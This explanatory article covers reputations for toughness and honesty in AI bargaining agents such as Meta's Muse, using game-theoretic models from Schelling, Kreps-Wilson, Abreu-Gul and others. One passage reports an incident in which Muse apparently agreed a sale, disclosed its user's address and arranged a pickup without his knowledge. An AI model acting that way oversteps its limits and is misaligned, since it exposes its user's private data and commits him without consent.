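# Reputation for Toughness and Reputation for Honesty in AI Bargaining Agents

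## What a reputation for toughness and a reputation for honesty are

A bargaining agent is a person or program that negotiates on someone else's behalf. Estate agents, lawyers and union officials have long done this work, and consumer software now does some of it too. Agents often become known for refusing to give ground, or for telling the truth and keeping their word. An agent's reputation matters to the person who employs it, because the other side in the next negotiation will decide what to offer partly based on that reputation.

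Meta released one such program, Muse, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists negotiation among its uses, along with selling a car for more and lowering a bill. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston whose Muse called companies to cancel one subscription and bargain down the price of another, saving him about $500 a year. By Meta's count, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada created Muse agents in the first month and a half. OpenAI has a rival product, Dots, and both products had launched in the UK by early December, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026).

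### One sale in numbers

Suppose a woman uses an agent of this kind to sell a bicycle. A dealer will give her $60 for it, so she wouldn't accept less from anyone else. The buyer who answers her listing would pay up to $100, because a shop sells a similar bicycle at that price. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. At $80, they gain $20 each; at $90, she gains $30 and the buyer gains $10.

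The seller is the *principal*, the person for whom the agent bargains. The buyer, along with any agent he uses, is the *counterpart*. Each side's *reservation value* is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. Hers is $60 and his is $100, so the *surplus*, the value that the deal creates, is $40. The dealer's offer is the seller's *outside option*, what she gets if she leaves this negotiation. If a second dealer offers her $70, her reservation value rises to $70 and the surplus shrinks to $30.

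Bargaining over the price alone is *distributive*, meaning that each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Suppose the seller could also deliver the bicycle, which would cost her $5 and is worth $15 to the buyer. The surplus grows to $50, and a price of $90 with delivery gives each side $25, compared with $20 each at $80 without delivery. Bargaining over several issues, where trades like this can enlarge the surplus, is *integrative*. The economist Thomas Schelling made nearly the same distinction between the "efficiency" and "distributional" aspects of bargaining, and his *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) dealt only with the distributional aspect. Much of the evidence on hard bargaining is also limited to distributive negotiations. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of hard and soft strategies, all in negotiations of this kind.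 In a sale with several issues, a seller who will discuss only her $90 price may never learn that the buyer values delivery.

A *reputation* is what other people believe about a party's type, based on what they have seen or heard of its conduct. Such a belief can affect the price a buyer pays. For example, a seller asks $90 for an item worth $100 to the buyer, who has one chance to reply. He can pay and gain $10, or he can offer $75. A flexible seller would accept the $75, giving the buyer a gain of $25, while an unbending one would refuse, leaving him with no gain. If he puts probability *q* on the unbending type, offering $75 gains him 25(1 − *q*) dollars on average, which is less than $10 once *q* exceeds 0.6. He then pays the $90, even to a seller who would have settled for $61.

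Suppose he starts out thinking that three sellers in ten are unbending, and then hears that this one refused a decent offer last month. Unbending sellers always refuse such offers; say that flexible ones do it one time in five, hoping for someone better. By Bayes' rule *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.68, and that single refusal has moved the price from $75 to $90. (Game theorists call the unbending seller a commitment type, a player who follows a fixed rule whatever it costs.)

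### Two traits, four combinations

*Toughness* here means holding to a demand, or carrying out retaliation, even when yielding would pay more at that moment. *Honesty* means stating facts truthfully and doing what one has announced, threats included. A bargainer can have both traits, either or neither, as the bicycle seller shows:

| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | "My price is $90 and I will not move." She means it, and turns down $85. | "I paid $88 for it, so I can't go below $90." She paid $50, but she does turn down $85. |
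| **Not tough** | "I'm asking $90, but I could come down a bit." She takes $75. | "My price is $90 and I will not move." She takes $75 an hour later. |

The same sentence appears in two of the cells, so when the seller says it, the buyer cannot tell which of the two kinds of seller he is dealing with. Her past conduct is his best evidence.

Writers on negotiation often fail to separate toughness from honesty. A textbook passage, O'Reilly's *Tough versus Soft Negotiators*, describes the tough negotiator as someone who demands a lot and concedes very little, and the soft one as someone who gives too much away and also reveals the reservation value. This treats candour as part of being soft. Honesty as defined here forbids false statements but does not require anyone to volunteer the truth. The tough seller in the table is therefore honest, since she has told no lies, even though she has not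 revealed her reservation value of $60.

People seem to judge hard bargaining separately from lying. In *Extending and testing a five factor model*, MBA students on a negotiation course rated 30 deceptive tactics from appropriate to inappropriate, and the ratings fell into five clusters. These included traditional competitive bargaining (such as pretending to be in no hurry), lying, and false promises. The ratings are students' opinions, so they are weak evidence of how anyone behaves. Every tactic on the list was also deceptive to some degree, so the competitive cluster is not a pure measure of toughness.

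### Facts and intentions

The distinction between lying and making false promises also matters, because a bargainer can be honest about intentions but not about facts, or the reverse. A seller may lie about what she paid for the bicycle and still deliver it on Saturday as promised.

Counterparts most want to know the reservation value. In *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*, Kinchlow (2026) lists the questions that buyers on Facebook Marketplace keep sending him, including "What's the lowest you'll take?" An agent bargaining for the bicycle seller could honestly answer $60 or decline to answer, but it would be dishonest to write that another buyer has already offered $85 when nobody has.

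American lawyers work under a looser standard. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. An official comment on the rule, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”*, adds that negotiators ordinarily do not take estimates of price, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. Todd, in an ethics column for the D.C. Bar, says the rule "permits a degree of guile". How much guile it permits is disputed. A law blog post, *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)*, cites the word "ordinarily" to argue that a false bottom line is sometimes a forbidden lie. So a lawyer can have a sound professional reputation for honesty and still misstate what the client would accept, which is dishonest under the definition used here.

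Statements of intention are harder to classify because the speaker can make them true afterwards. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to twenty, facing a seller who knows it. The buyer announces that he is resolved not to go above sixteen, and the seller gives in. Schelling asks whether the buyer fooled the seller or convinced him of the truth, and thinks that "bluffing" does not capture what happened. The bicycle seller's "the lowest I'll take is $90" is ambiguous in the same way. It is false as a claim about the price at which she would be better off keeping the bicycle. But it is true as a prediction of what she will do if she really will refuse $89, so a tough seller can say it honestly, while a flexible seller would be lying.

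### Tone, firmness and aggression

Neither trait has much to do with warmth, which is a matter of tone. The seller can hold at $90 in a friendly message or concede at the first counteroffer in a rude one. Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, compared "warm and friendly" with "tough and firm" negotiators while keeping the first offers the same, and found that the two styles differed mainly in length and politeness. "Tough" in that study describes wording, whereas here it describes how firmly an agent holds its position.

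Toughness covers two kinds of conduct that affect the counterpart differently. Firmness means refusing an offer. If the seller turns down $85, the buyer goes to the shop and has lost only the time he spent. Aggression means threatening or inflicting something worse, such as a bad review for a buyer who will not pay the asking price. Schelling notes that with some threats a party only states what it would do anyway, as when a firm warns that it will match a rival's price cut. With others, the threatener announces an act that would hurt both sides and that he has no reason to carry out except that he said he would. An agent that carries out such a threat has been honest about its intentions, so an honest agent may still treat its counterpart harshly.

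### Why being unable to yield can pay

Schelling's central claim is that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes a legally binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At $16,001 the house would now cost him $21,001, more than it is worth to him. Since he would now lose by paying more than $16,000, "the buyer need simply present the truth", as Schelling puts it. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale will accept that price.

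The manoeuvre can fail in several ways. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller might also pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. And if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to $19,000, there is no sale and both lose. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* formally models the same idea, with the cost of conceding as the source of commitment.

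Few people can arrange such a bet, so Schelling looks for substitutes in ordinary life. One is reputation, since a party that visibly has many other negotiations ahead can say that a concession here would weaken its position in all of them. Another is an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, provided the other side can see this. A buyer's representative whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in as strong a position as the man with the bet.

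A program might seem an ideal representative of this sort. It follows written instructions, does not tire, and does not get embarrassed when a sale falls through over five dollars. Its principal may even be out of reach, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experimental market in which agents closed deals for the company's employees without consulting them.

The consumer products of late 2026 fit the description less well. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta, so a counterpart can assume that a human is close by and could approve $80. The user can also change the instructions at any time. Most importantly, the counterpart does not see the instructions, and any program can produce the sentence "I am not authorised to go below $90", whatever its actual orders. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes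 a separate program, Sentinel, that could in principle help. It allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user, and users can limit a permission to a single transaction. If Sentinel enforced a price floor, it would serve the same purpose as Schelling's absent board, but only for a counterpart who could inspect the setting, and the audit trail that Meta describes is for the user. For now, a program's stated limit probably has to become credible the way a person's does, through a history of refusing.

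### What the record shows, who sees it and whose name is on it

Schelling points out that a party can stake its reputation on a demand only if both the opening position and the final outcome become known. A list of sale prices does not reveal firmness, since $90 may be a demand that the seller held to or a retreat from $120. The list also omits the best evidence of toughness, which is a refusal that ended in no sale. A record of honesty seldom includes lies about reservation values. A buyer who expected delivery on Saturday knows by Sunday whether the seller kept her promise, but he will probably never learn that she would have taken $60.

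In March, for example, Meta (2026) announced selling tools for Facebook Marketplace. AI can answer buyers' questions, and a summary at the top of the seller's profile shows her listing history, the types of items sold and her rating. The summary may help a buyer judge whether the seller is reliable, but it gives him little information about whether she sticks to her price.

A reputation's audience matters as much as its contents. When two parties will meet again, each is the other's audience. In Schelling's example, one explains, "If I conceded to you here, you would revise your estimate of me". When outsiders can see the outcome, a concession to one counterpart affects dealings with the others. A union that bargains with many employers can cite those other negotiations as a reason not to concede to an employer that deals with no other union, and the employer's best reply may be to insist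 on secrecy.

A reputation also depends on the name to which the record attaches. In September 2026 a tech reviewer, Matt Robb, posted screenshots of Muse bargaining with a Marketplace buyer, agreeing a price, giving out Robb's address and arranging a pickup, all without his realising that anyone was coming. Meta said it was looking into the case, and Sood (2026) cautions in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots do not establish whether Muse exceeded its permissions. Either way, the listing was Robb's, and a complaint from the buyer who waited at his building would have counted against him. If records attached to the individual agent instead, a principal could discard an agent with a bad record and start a new one.

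Counterparts may also form beliefs about the underlying model, which many principals share. One model, Muse Spark, powers the Muse agents, and someone who has bargained with a few of them may expect the same conduct from the other ten million. A single user can then do little to improve her agent's reputation and has little reason to try. If her agent gives up a sale to show that Muse agents hold firm, she bears the whole loss, while other users get almost all of the benefit.

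## Theory: why a reputation for toughness pays between two bargainers

A bargainer who gives up a sale to look tough accepts a loss now in the hope of gaining in later negotiations. Economists first worked out when this is worthwhile using models in which an established firm can retaliate against any newcomer by starting a price war.

### Fighting one rival to deter the next

The puzzle comes from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has a branch in each of many towns, and in each town one rival decides whether to open a shop. The rivals decide in turn, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival stays out, the chain earns, say, 2 in that town and the rival gets nothing. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, the chain gets 0 and the rival gets 0.5. If the chain starts a price war instead, it loses 1 and the rival loses 0.5.

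Selten showed that if the players are perfectly rational and know all of these payoffs, every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals looks like a sensible way to keep the rest away. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share, and the last rival enters. Nothing the chain does in the second-to-last town can change that, so it has no reason to fight there either, and that rival enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

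*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes one assumption, so that rivals see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it profits from price wars. A weak chain now has a reason to fight, because sharing would reveal that it is weak. With the payoffs above, a rival enters only if he puts the chance of a fight at one half or less. So whenever a rival enters and the chain fights, by Bayes' rule the probability that the chain is strong at least doubles, because a strong chain always fights and the rival expected a fight at most half the time. That probability cannot double many times before it passes one half, and from then on nobody enters.

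In Kreps and Wilson's example, the rivals start out believing there is a one-in-ten chance that the chain is strong. They all stay out until three towns remain. The next rival enters, and a weak chain fights with probability one third. If the chain fights, the remaining rivals raise their estimate that it is strong to one in four. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

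Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by giving rivals a different doubt, that the chain might follow a mechanical rule of always fighting. In one example, each rival has an alternative worth at least three quarters of what he would get from a shared market. If the chance that the chain follows this rule is about one in a thousand, at most 4 rivals will enter against a chain that always fights, however many towns there are. At one in a million the limit is 9, and at one in a billion it is 14, so the chain seldom has to fight.

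Both results depend on a long future. A chain with the payoffs above gives in to the first rival if it values profit in the next town at less than a third of profit in this one. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it and the sooner the next use comes. By that reasoning, a company whose agent handles thousands of refund disputes a month has far more to gain from a reputation for toughness than a woman selling one bicycle. Kreps and Wilson also acknowledge that reputation is easy to destroy in their model, where one act of sharing ruins it for good, and that this fragility seems to be part of what makes it effective.

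The analogy with bargaining is imperfect, though. A chain store gains when rivals stay away, but a bargainer needs the counterpart to negotiate and agree, so toughness has to raise the bargainer's share without losing the deal.

### When only one side might be stubborn

Take the bicycle sale again, with its $40 of surplus between $60 and $100. Suppose there is some chance that the seller is stubborn and will never take less than $84, which would give her 0.6 of the surplus. The buyer is certainly flexible, and neither can get a better deal elsewhere.

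Roger Myerson analysed this situation in a 1991 textbook. He showed that if the two can exchange offers quickly enough, the buyer agrees to $84 almost at once, however small the chance that the seller is stubborn. This holds even if the buyer is somewhat more patient than the seller. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) builds on this result.

The buyer would resist only in the hope that the seller is flexible and about to give in. Each time she refuses, it becomes more likely that she is stubborn, so at some point he will stop resisting. Just before that point, a flexible seller would rather wait a moment longer and collect $84 than reveal herself. The buyer therefore gains nothing from the last stretch of resistance and should stop before it begins. The same argument applies to the stretch before that, and so on back to the start.

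When the buyer could reply only once, he paid the full price only if he strongly suspected that the seller would not lower it. Here the seller can keep refusing, so even a tiny chance that the seller is not bluffing is enough. This is the best case for a reputation for toughness, because a seller who is almost certainly bluffing gets the same price as one who is not.

### When both sides might be stubborn

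Abreu and Gul let both parties have such a reputation. Suppose a stubborn seller insists on $84 and a stubborn buyer on $76. Each demands 0.6 of the surplus, or $24, and whoever gives in gets the remaining 0.4, or $16. The seller is stubborn with probability 0.10 and the buyer with probability 0.05. For both, a deal loses value at the same rate *r*, here 5% a day, either because they want the money sooner or because something may end the negotiation.

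A flexible seller will also ask for $84, because any other demand would show that she is flexible, and by Myerson's argument a party known to be flexible gives in to one who may be stubborn. A flexible buyer imitates the stubborn type for the same reason, so each side has only to decide when to stop. This is a *war of attrition*, in which each waits for the other to give in and both lose by waiting. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, bargaining reduces to this contest whatever the rules about who makes offers and when.

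In a drawn-out contest, each side gives in at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. Consider a flexible buyer deciding whether to hold out for another day. He could have 0.4 now, so a day's delay loses him 0.4*r*. If the seller gives in first, he gets 0.6, a gain of 0.2. If she were likely to give in soon, he would never concede, and if she were unlikely to, he would concede immediately. The contest can last only if he is indifferent, which requires her daily rate of giving in, λ, to satisfy 0.2λ = 0.4*r*. So λ = *r*(1 − 0.6)/(2 × 0.6 − 1) = 2*r*, or 10% a day. The seller faces the same calculation, so the buyer gives in at the same rate.

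Only flexible parties ever give in, so holding out builds a reputation for toughness. At a concession rate of 10% a day, about half of all sellers would have conceded within a week, so a seller who hasn't is twice as likely to be stubborn as she was at the start. The probability that she is stubborn rises from 0.10 to about 0.20 after one week and 0.40 after two, and it reaches 1 on day 23. The buyer's probability starts at 0.05 and would take 30 days to reach 1.

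These dates have to coincide. Suppose that on day 23 the buyer became certain that the seller was stubborn, while the seller still thought the buyer might be flexible. A flexible buyer would give in at once. But then a flexible seller on day 22 would have a large chance of winning by waiting another day, and would stop conceding. That contradicts the steady 10% a day that kept the buyer in the contest. A burst of concession at any other date after the start would cause the same problem, so the buyer can only make up the difference at the start.

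The buyer does this by giving in at once with probability 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Stubborn buyers then make up 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 of those who hold out, which puts the two sides level. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, points out that a probability of this kind counts both types of buyer. So a flexible buyer gives in at once with probability 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

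A flexible seller thus has an even chance of getting 0.6 of the surplus immediately. Otherwise she enters a contest that is worth 0.4 to her, since she is always indifferent between continuing and giving in. On average she gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, or $20. A flexible buyer gets 0.4 on average, or $16, which he could have had by accepting her price at the start. Together they expect 0.9 of the surplus, so delay costs them 0.1, or $4.

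The same formulas give the results for other reputations:

| Chance seller is stubborn | Chance buyer is stubborn | Who gives in at once | Flexible seller expects | Flexible buyer expects | Lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | Buyer, 90% of the time | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | Buyer, 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Seller, 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

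When both sides make equal demands and are equally patient, only the ratio of their reputations matters, and only the side with the stronger reputation gains. A buyer who raises his reputation from 0.01 to 0.10 gains nothing, but he lowers the seller's payoff by 0.18, which is lost to delay. He starts to gain only when his reputation exceeds hers.

Demanding too much can also weaken a bargainer's position. Suppose the seller asks for 0.8 of the surplus, a price of $92, and sellers who stubbornly insist on that price are as common as before. The buyer would now get only 0.2 by giving in, so he loses little by waiting, and a slow rate of concession by the seller is enough to keep him holding out. Because she concedes at a slow rate, her reputation also grows slowly. She becomes the weaker party, gives in at once more than half the time, and expects 0.4 of the surplus instead of 0.5.

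### What happens as stubborn bargainers become rare

Much of the theoretical interest is in the case where nearly everybody is flexible. Suppose the seller is twice as patient as the buyer, losing 2.5% a day while he loses 5%, and both still demand 0.6. She has to give in faster to keep an impatient buyer waiting, so her reputation grows twice as fast as his. If both start with the same small probability *z* of being stubborn, the buyer gives in at once with probability 1 − √*z*, which is 0.9 when *z* is 0.01 and 0.99 when *z* is 0.0001. When stubborn types are rarer, both reputations have further to grow, so the difference in speed matters more.

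The buyer can defend himself by asking for less, because a modest demand makes his reputation grow faster. If he asks for a third of the surplus, he beats any seller who wants more than two thirds. Likewise, a seller who asks for two thirds beats any buyer who wants more than a third. So they settle on that split almost immediately, at a price of about $87. In general, Abreu and Gul find that delay vanishes and the more patient side gets more. Party *i* gets a share *r*ⱼ/(*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ), where *r*ᵢ is its own rate of impatience and *r*ⱼ is the other side's.

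A standard model of alternating offers without stubborn types also gives this division. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, lists three conditions for this match: offers are frequent, stubborn types are rare and about equally rare on both sides, and stubborn types make a wide enough range of demands. The worked example fails the last condition because its only stubborn demand is 0.6. If the parties are equally patient, even stubbornness probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005 produce the same 50% chance of immediate concession and the same loss of 0.1. If there were also stubborn types who wanted about half, equally patient parties would imitate them and agree at once.

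In the limit, then, toughness gets a bargainer no more than patience alone would. But Abreu and Gul show that a bargainer who is vastly more likely than the other to be stubborn gets nearly the largest share that any of its stubborn types would demand.

### The cost of two tough reputations

Kreps and Wilson found something close to a war of attrition. In their model, one chain repeatedly faces one rival, who also has a reputation because he might be the kind who profits from entering even when the chain fights. The two then play what Kreps and Wilson call a game of "chicken". In each round, a weak party gives in with a small probability and otherwise dares the other to go on, although both will almost certainly lose money in the short run. Once their reputations are equally strong, a weak party expects to gain nothing from the contest.

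The fight occurs only if both sides expect to play again. When Kreps and Wilson replaced the single rival with a series of rivals who each play once, a weak first rival nearly always stayed out. Milgrom and Roberts suggest a real case that resembles the two-sided version. When Procter & Gamble introduced its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was already selling, fierce price wars broke out. The price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City.

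Two stubborn parties never agree, which is worse than delay. In the worked example they meet once in 200 negotiations. If half of all sellers and half of all buyers were stubborn, a quarter of negotiations would end with no sale, even though the two sides had $40 to share in each one. In this model a party does better if it only appears stubborn. A flexible party in that market would still expect 0.4, but a stubborn one would expect only about 0.26, because it cannot give in even after the other side has shown that it never will.

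### Which demands stubborn players make

All of these results depend on the kind of stubborn player the modeller assumes. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeller could get any result by choosing the small doubt cleverly. When it comes to making that choice, they warned, "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". Abreu and Gul's stubborn players demand a fixed share and refuse anything less. If some of them asked for 0.6 but would accept 0.48, the order and timing of offers could matter again.

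Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, considered a much wider range of stubborn players, who can raise their demands over time, reward or punish concessions, and harm the other side while the bargaining lasts. As such players become rare, a flexible party can secure its predicted share with a very simple posture. It asks for the same amount in every period and meanwhile carries out a fixed threat, chosen for its effect on the final division. This result supports the theory, but it assumes that stubborn players announce their type truthfully at the start.

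*Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets stubborn players choose their own opening demand, knowing that they will be unable to retreat from it. Sanktjohanser has in mind leaders such as Theresa May, who would have suffered politically at home if she had abandoned her public "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations. Both sides announce their demands simultaneously, and flexible players can give in later.

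In one of her examples, each side is stubborn with probability 0.10 and everybody asks for either a third or four fifths of the surplus. Flexible players choose the high demand 62% of the time and stubborn players 77% of the time. A flexible player expects 0.37 of the surplus and a stubborn one 0.36, so more than a quarter of it is wasted. Nobody asks for half because the other side would take an unexpected demand as a sign of flexibility and refuse to give in to it. That belief is enough to keep everyone at the two wasteful demands. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, stubborn players make their fixed demands whatever anyone believes, so beliefs cannot stop those demands from being made.

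The waste does not vanish as stubborn players become rare. With the same two demands, each side still expects only about 0.41, and other pairs of demands can produce any expected payoff between zero and one half. Sanktjohanser also finds outcomes in which a high demand signals flexibility. For example, if half the players are stubborn, the stubborn ones may ask for a third and the flexible ones for four fifths. When the two kinds meet, the flexible player gives in at once. The stubborn player asks for less because it cannot back down if it asks for too much.

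When nearly everyone is stubborn, her symmetric outcomes narrow to two extremes, in which either everybody asks for half and agrees or deadlock leaves both sides with almost nothing. When stubborn players are rare, many outcomes are possible, but she shows that this result is fragile. If a few players always demand exactly half, whatever others think of them, then in outcomes where both types make the same demands, payoffs return to one half each as stubborn players of every kind become rare.

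### Setting an agent's demand

A principal who gives an agent a price floor that can't be changed during the negotiation resembles Sanktjohanser's stubborn player. She chooses the demand knowing that the agent cannot retreat from it. Her best choice then depends on what counterparts expect of such agents, and the payoffs don't determine those expectations. The same agents could reach quick, even deals in a market where people expect fixed demands to be near half, but waste much of the surplus in a market where people don't. The model does give her one reason for restraint, which is that a floor the agent can't lower does her the most harm when the other side has one too.

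An agent that checks with its user before closing a deal may name a price without knowing whether the user would approve a lower one. Shinsuke Kambe modelled players who learn only after making their demands whether they are bound by them. Sanktjohanser's 2020 version of *Optimally Stubborn* gives the example of a company that restricts a manager's flexibility after events have turned against it. Kambe's model agrees with Abreu and Gul's that as the chance of being bound shrinks, delay disappears and patience determines the shares. For an agent, this means the user's patience, so if the seller needs the money by Friday, a buyer who knows this has the advantage.

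If counterparts judge agents by their shared underlying model, two users of the same product have equal reputations. In the worked example, neither side then gives in immediately, and a fifth of the surplus is lost to delay. If the developer makes every agent look tougher, raising the chance of meeting a stubborn one from 0.05 to 0.10, flexible agents still expect 0.4 each, but the chance of permanent deadlock rises from 1 in 400 to 1 in 100.

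## Theory: toughness when counterparts can leave or see other deals

In Abreu and Gul's model, a flexible buyer facing a possibly stubborn seller can only wait or give in. The model leaves out that a buyer in a market can often go to another seller, and may hear about the first seller's other deals.

### When the counterpart can walk away

Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, gave both sides somewhere else to go. Suppose a buyer and a seller have $100 to divide and are equally patient, and each might be a stubborn type who insists on $70. Giving in to a stubborn party leaves $30. Suppose also that each could get $35 by dealing with someone else. (The $100 counts everything the deal would create, before deducting these outside options.)

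A flexible buyer convinced that the seller is stubborn would now leave, since $35 is better than $30. A flexible seller can therefore never collect $70 by posing as stubborn. The longer she holds out, the more likely he is to leave, and then she gets only her own $35. In a war of attrition she would still have a reason to pose, because a party known to be flexible gives in to one who may be stubborn. Here she can reveal that she is flexible without having to give in, because she would also rather leave than accept $30. Both sides therefore show that they are flexible as soon as they can and split the $100 according to how patient they are, at $50 each.

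A principal who had really fixed her agent's demand at $70 would never sell to a flexible buyer. This depends on the size of the demand. If stubborn types ask for $60, a buyer who gives in keeps $40, which is better than leaving, and the war of attrition returns. In this example, the outside options make it useless to pretend to be committed to any demand above $65, while stubbornness about a lower demand can still be profitable.

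Compte and Jehiel find much the same when the outside option becomes available only later. A tough agent is in its best position when only it has a good outside option, because it can then gain a great deal by posing as stubborn, while its counterpart still gains nothing by doing so. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009) work through this case in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*. If the seller can get $35 elsewhere and the buyer can get nothing, the buyer can't win by posing as stubborn, because the seller would leave. The seller can, because the buyer would rather have $30 than nothing, so the seller gets close to $70 almost immediately. With no outside options and equal reputations, each would have expected only $30.

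Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types*, found some experimental support for the two-sided result. Outside options reduced imitation of stubborn types and led to timely agreement, but only when participants shared a belief about what counted as stubborn. That condition may be hard to meet in a market for used bicycles, where buyers disagree about which prices are outrageous and which are ordinary opening offers.

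These models also assume that each side knows what the other could get elsewhere. When a seller doesn't know a buyer's alternatives, the buyer's ability to leave can help the seller stay firm. According to the Coase conjecture, a seller who is free to cut her price tomorrow ends up charging very little, because buyers wait for the cuts. *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014) shows that this fails if buyers have outside options. Buyers with little to gain leave at once instead of waiting, so the seller has no reason to lower her price later. She charges the monopoly price in every period, even without a reputation for toughness.

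*Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) adds stubborn types to a sale of this kind. When these types are rare and varied, the seller can in effect make a final offer at any price below a limit. The limit is the lowest outside option any buyer might have or half the lowest value any buyer might place on the good, whichever is larger. If the lowest outside option is $20 and the lowest value is $100, the limit is $50. There is little delay, but some buyers leave.

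### Two sellers competing for one buyer

So far the outside option has been a fixed sum. In *Searching for a Bargain* (Özyurt 2015), it is another seller, who may be stubborn too. Two sellers post prices for the same good. The buyer can accept either price by phone, or visit one seller, make a counteroffer and haggle. He can leave and try the other seller at a very small cost.

Suppose two sellers offer identical bicycles, each worth $60 to its seller and $100 to the buyer, and both ask $84. Ordinarily, one seller would cut her price to $80 to win the sale, the other would go lower, and competition would push the price down to $60. In Özyurt's model, the price may stay above $60 because a seller who cuts her price can lose the sale.

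If flexible sellers in this market all ask $84, only a stubborn seller would ask $80, so the buyer concludes that the price-cutter will never go lower. Since he can buy from her at $80 whenever he wants, he visits her rival first and makes a final offer of barely more than $60. A flexible rival accepts, because otherwise he will buy from the price-cutter. The rival can't do better by offering $79, since any price other than $84 would reveal that she is flexible, and she would then get no more than his offer. The price-cutter makes a sale only if her rival is stubborn, so if the chance of that is 5%, her chance of a sale is also 5%.

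Sellers therefore have no reason to undercut each other, and Özyurt finds that any price from the sellers' cost up to the monopoly price can last. This remains true as stubborn types become very rare and when there are more than two sellers. In two-party models, the other side concedes immediately to a bargainer it believes to be stubborn, but in Özyurt's model the buyer keeps such a seller as a fallback while he bargains with another.

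The argument relies on the buyer taking an unexpected price as a sign that the seller is stubborn. In Özyurt's model, each stubborn seller has a fixed price, so a price that no flexible seller would name can only come from a stubborn one. In Sanktjohanser's model, where stubborn players choose their own demands, the other side can take an unexpected demand as a sign of flexibility.

High prices last only if the buyer's own reputation is poor. Suppose he offers $76 against the sellers' $84, everyone is equally patient, and each seller is stubborn with probability 0.10. Against a single seller, he would need a reputation above 0.10 to gain anything. With two sellers and almost no cost of switching, the threshold falls to about 0.01 under Özyurt's formula. The buyer can raise his reputation from 0.01 to 0.10 by holding out against one seller, then leave and use it against the other. This works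 only if the second seller can see how long he held out. When Özyurt makes buyers anonymous, the sellers have more power, though they still don't gain by undercutting each other.

### A market where everyone bargains

The published version of *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2014) models a much larger market. Buyers and sellers keep arriving and meet at random in pairs. Each pair bargains, and either party can leave and wait for a new partner. Some people on each side are stubborn. The outside option is now another negotiation of the same kind, so its value depends on how everyone else bargains.

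Atakan and Ekmekci find that people still have a reason to be stubborn in such a market, contrary to what Compte and Jehiel's result might suggest. Although there is always another partner, people's prospects elsewhere never become good enough to discourage stubbornness. Suppose 1,000 buyers and 1,000 sellers arrive each day, of whom 10 buyers and 20 sellers are stubborn. If flexible people refused to deal with stubborn ones, the 980 flexible sellers would trade with 980 of the 990 flexible buyers, leaving 10 flexible buyers without a partner each day. The queue of buyers would grow, and their prospects would worsen until they were willing to accept a stubborn seller's terms. Flexible sellers would then have a reason to pose as stubborn again.

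In this model, neither side can expect more from the market than a stubborn counterpart would leave it. If stubborn types on both sides demand 0.7 of the surplus, each side expects at most about 0.3, and at least 0.4 is wasted. In the 2014 version, the waste comes from long delays and occasional breakdowns, and access to the market increases it. The waste also persists when stubborn types are a negligible part of the market. The exception is when exactly the same fraction of each side is stubborn, in which case an efficient outcome is possible, as are wasteful ones.

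The outcome is very different when one side is scarce. Suppose there are 1,000 sellers a day and 1,200 buyers. Some buyers must go home without a bicycle, so a buyer has almost no prospects elsewhere and will accept a stubborn seller's terms. A seller can easily find another buyer, so she will not accept a stubborn buyer's terms. As in the one-sided case, every seller imitates the greediest stubborn seller, and buyers agree almost immediately. If that type demands 0.7, sellers get about 0.7, even if equal patience would otherwise have given them 0.5. Buyers who find a seller pay more, but the queue of buyers is shorter because buyers will not wait as long for a worse deal. Atakan and Ekmekci conclude that stubborn types make this market more efficient. Buyers are no worse off overall, because some of them have to go home with or without stubborn types, and so staying in the market can be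 worth no more to a buyer than leaving.

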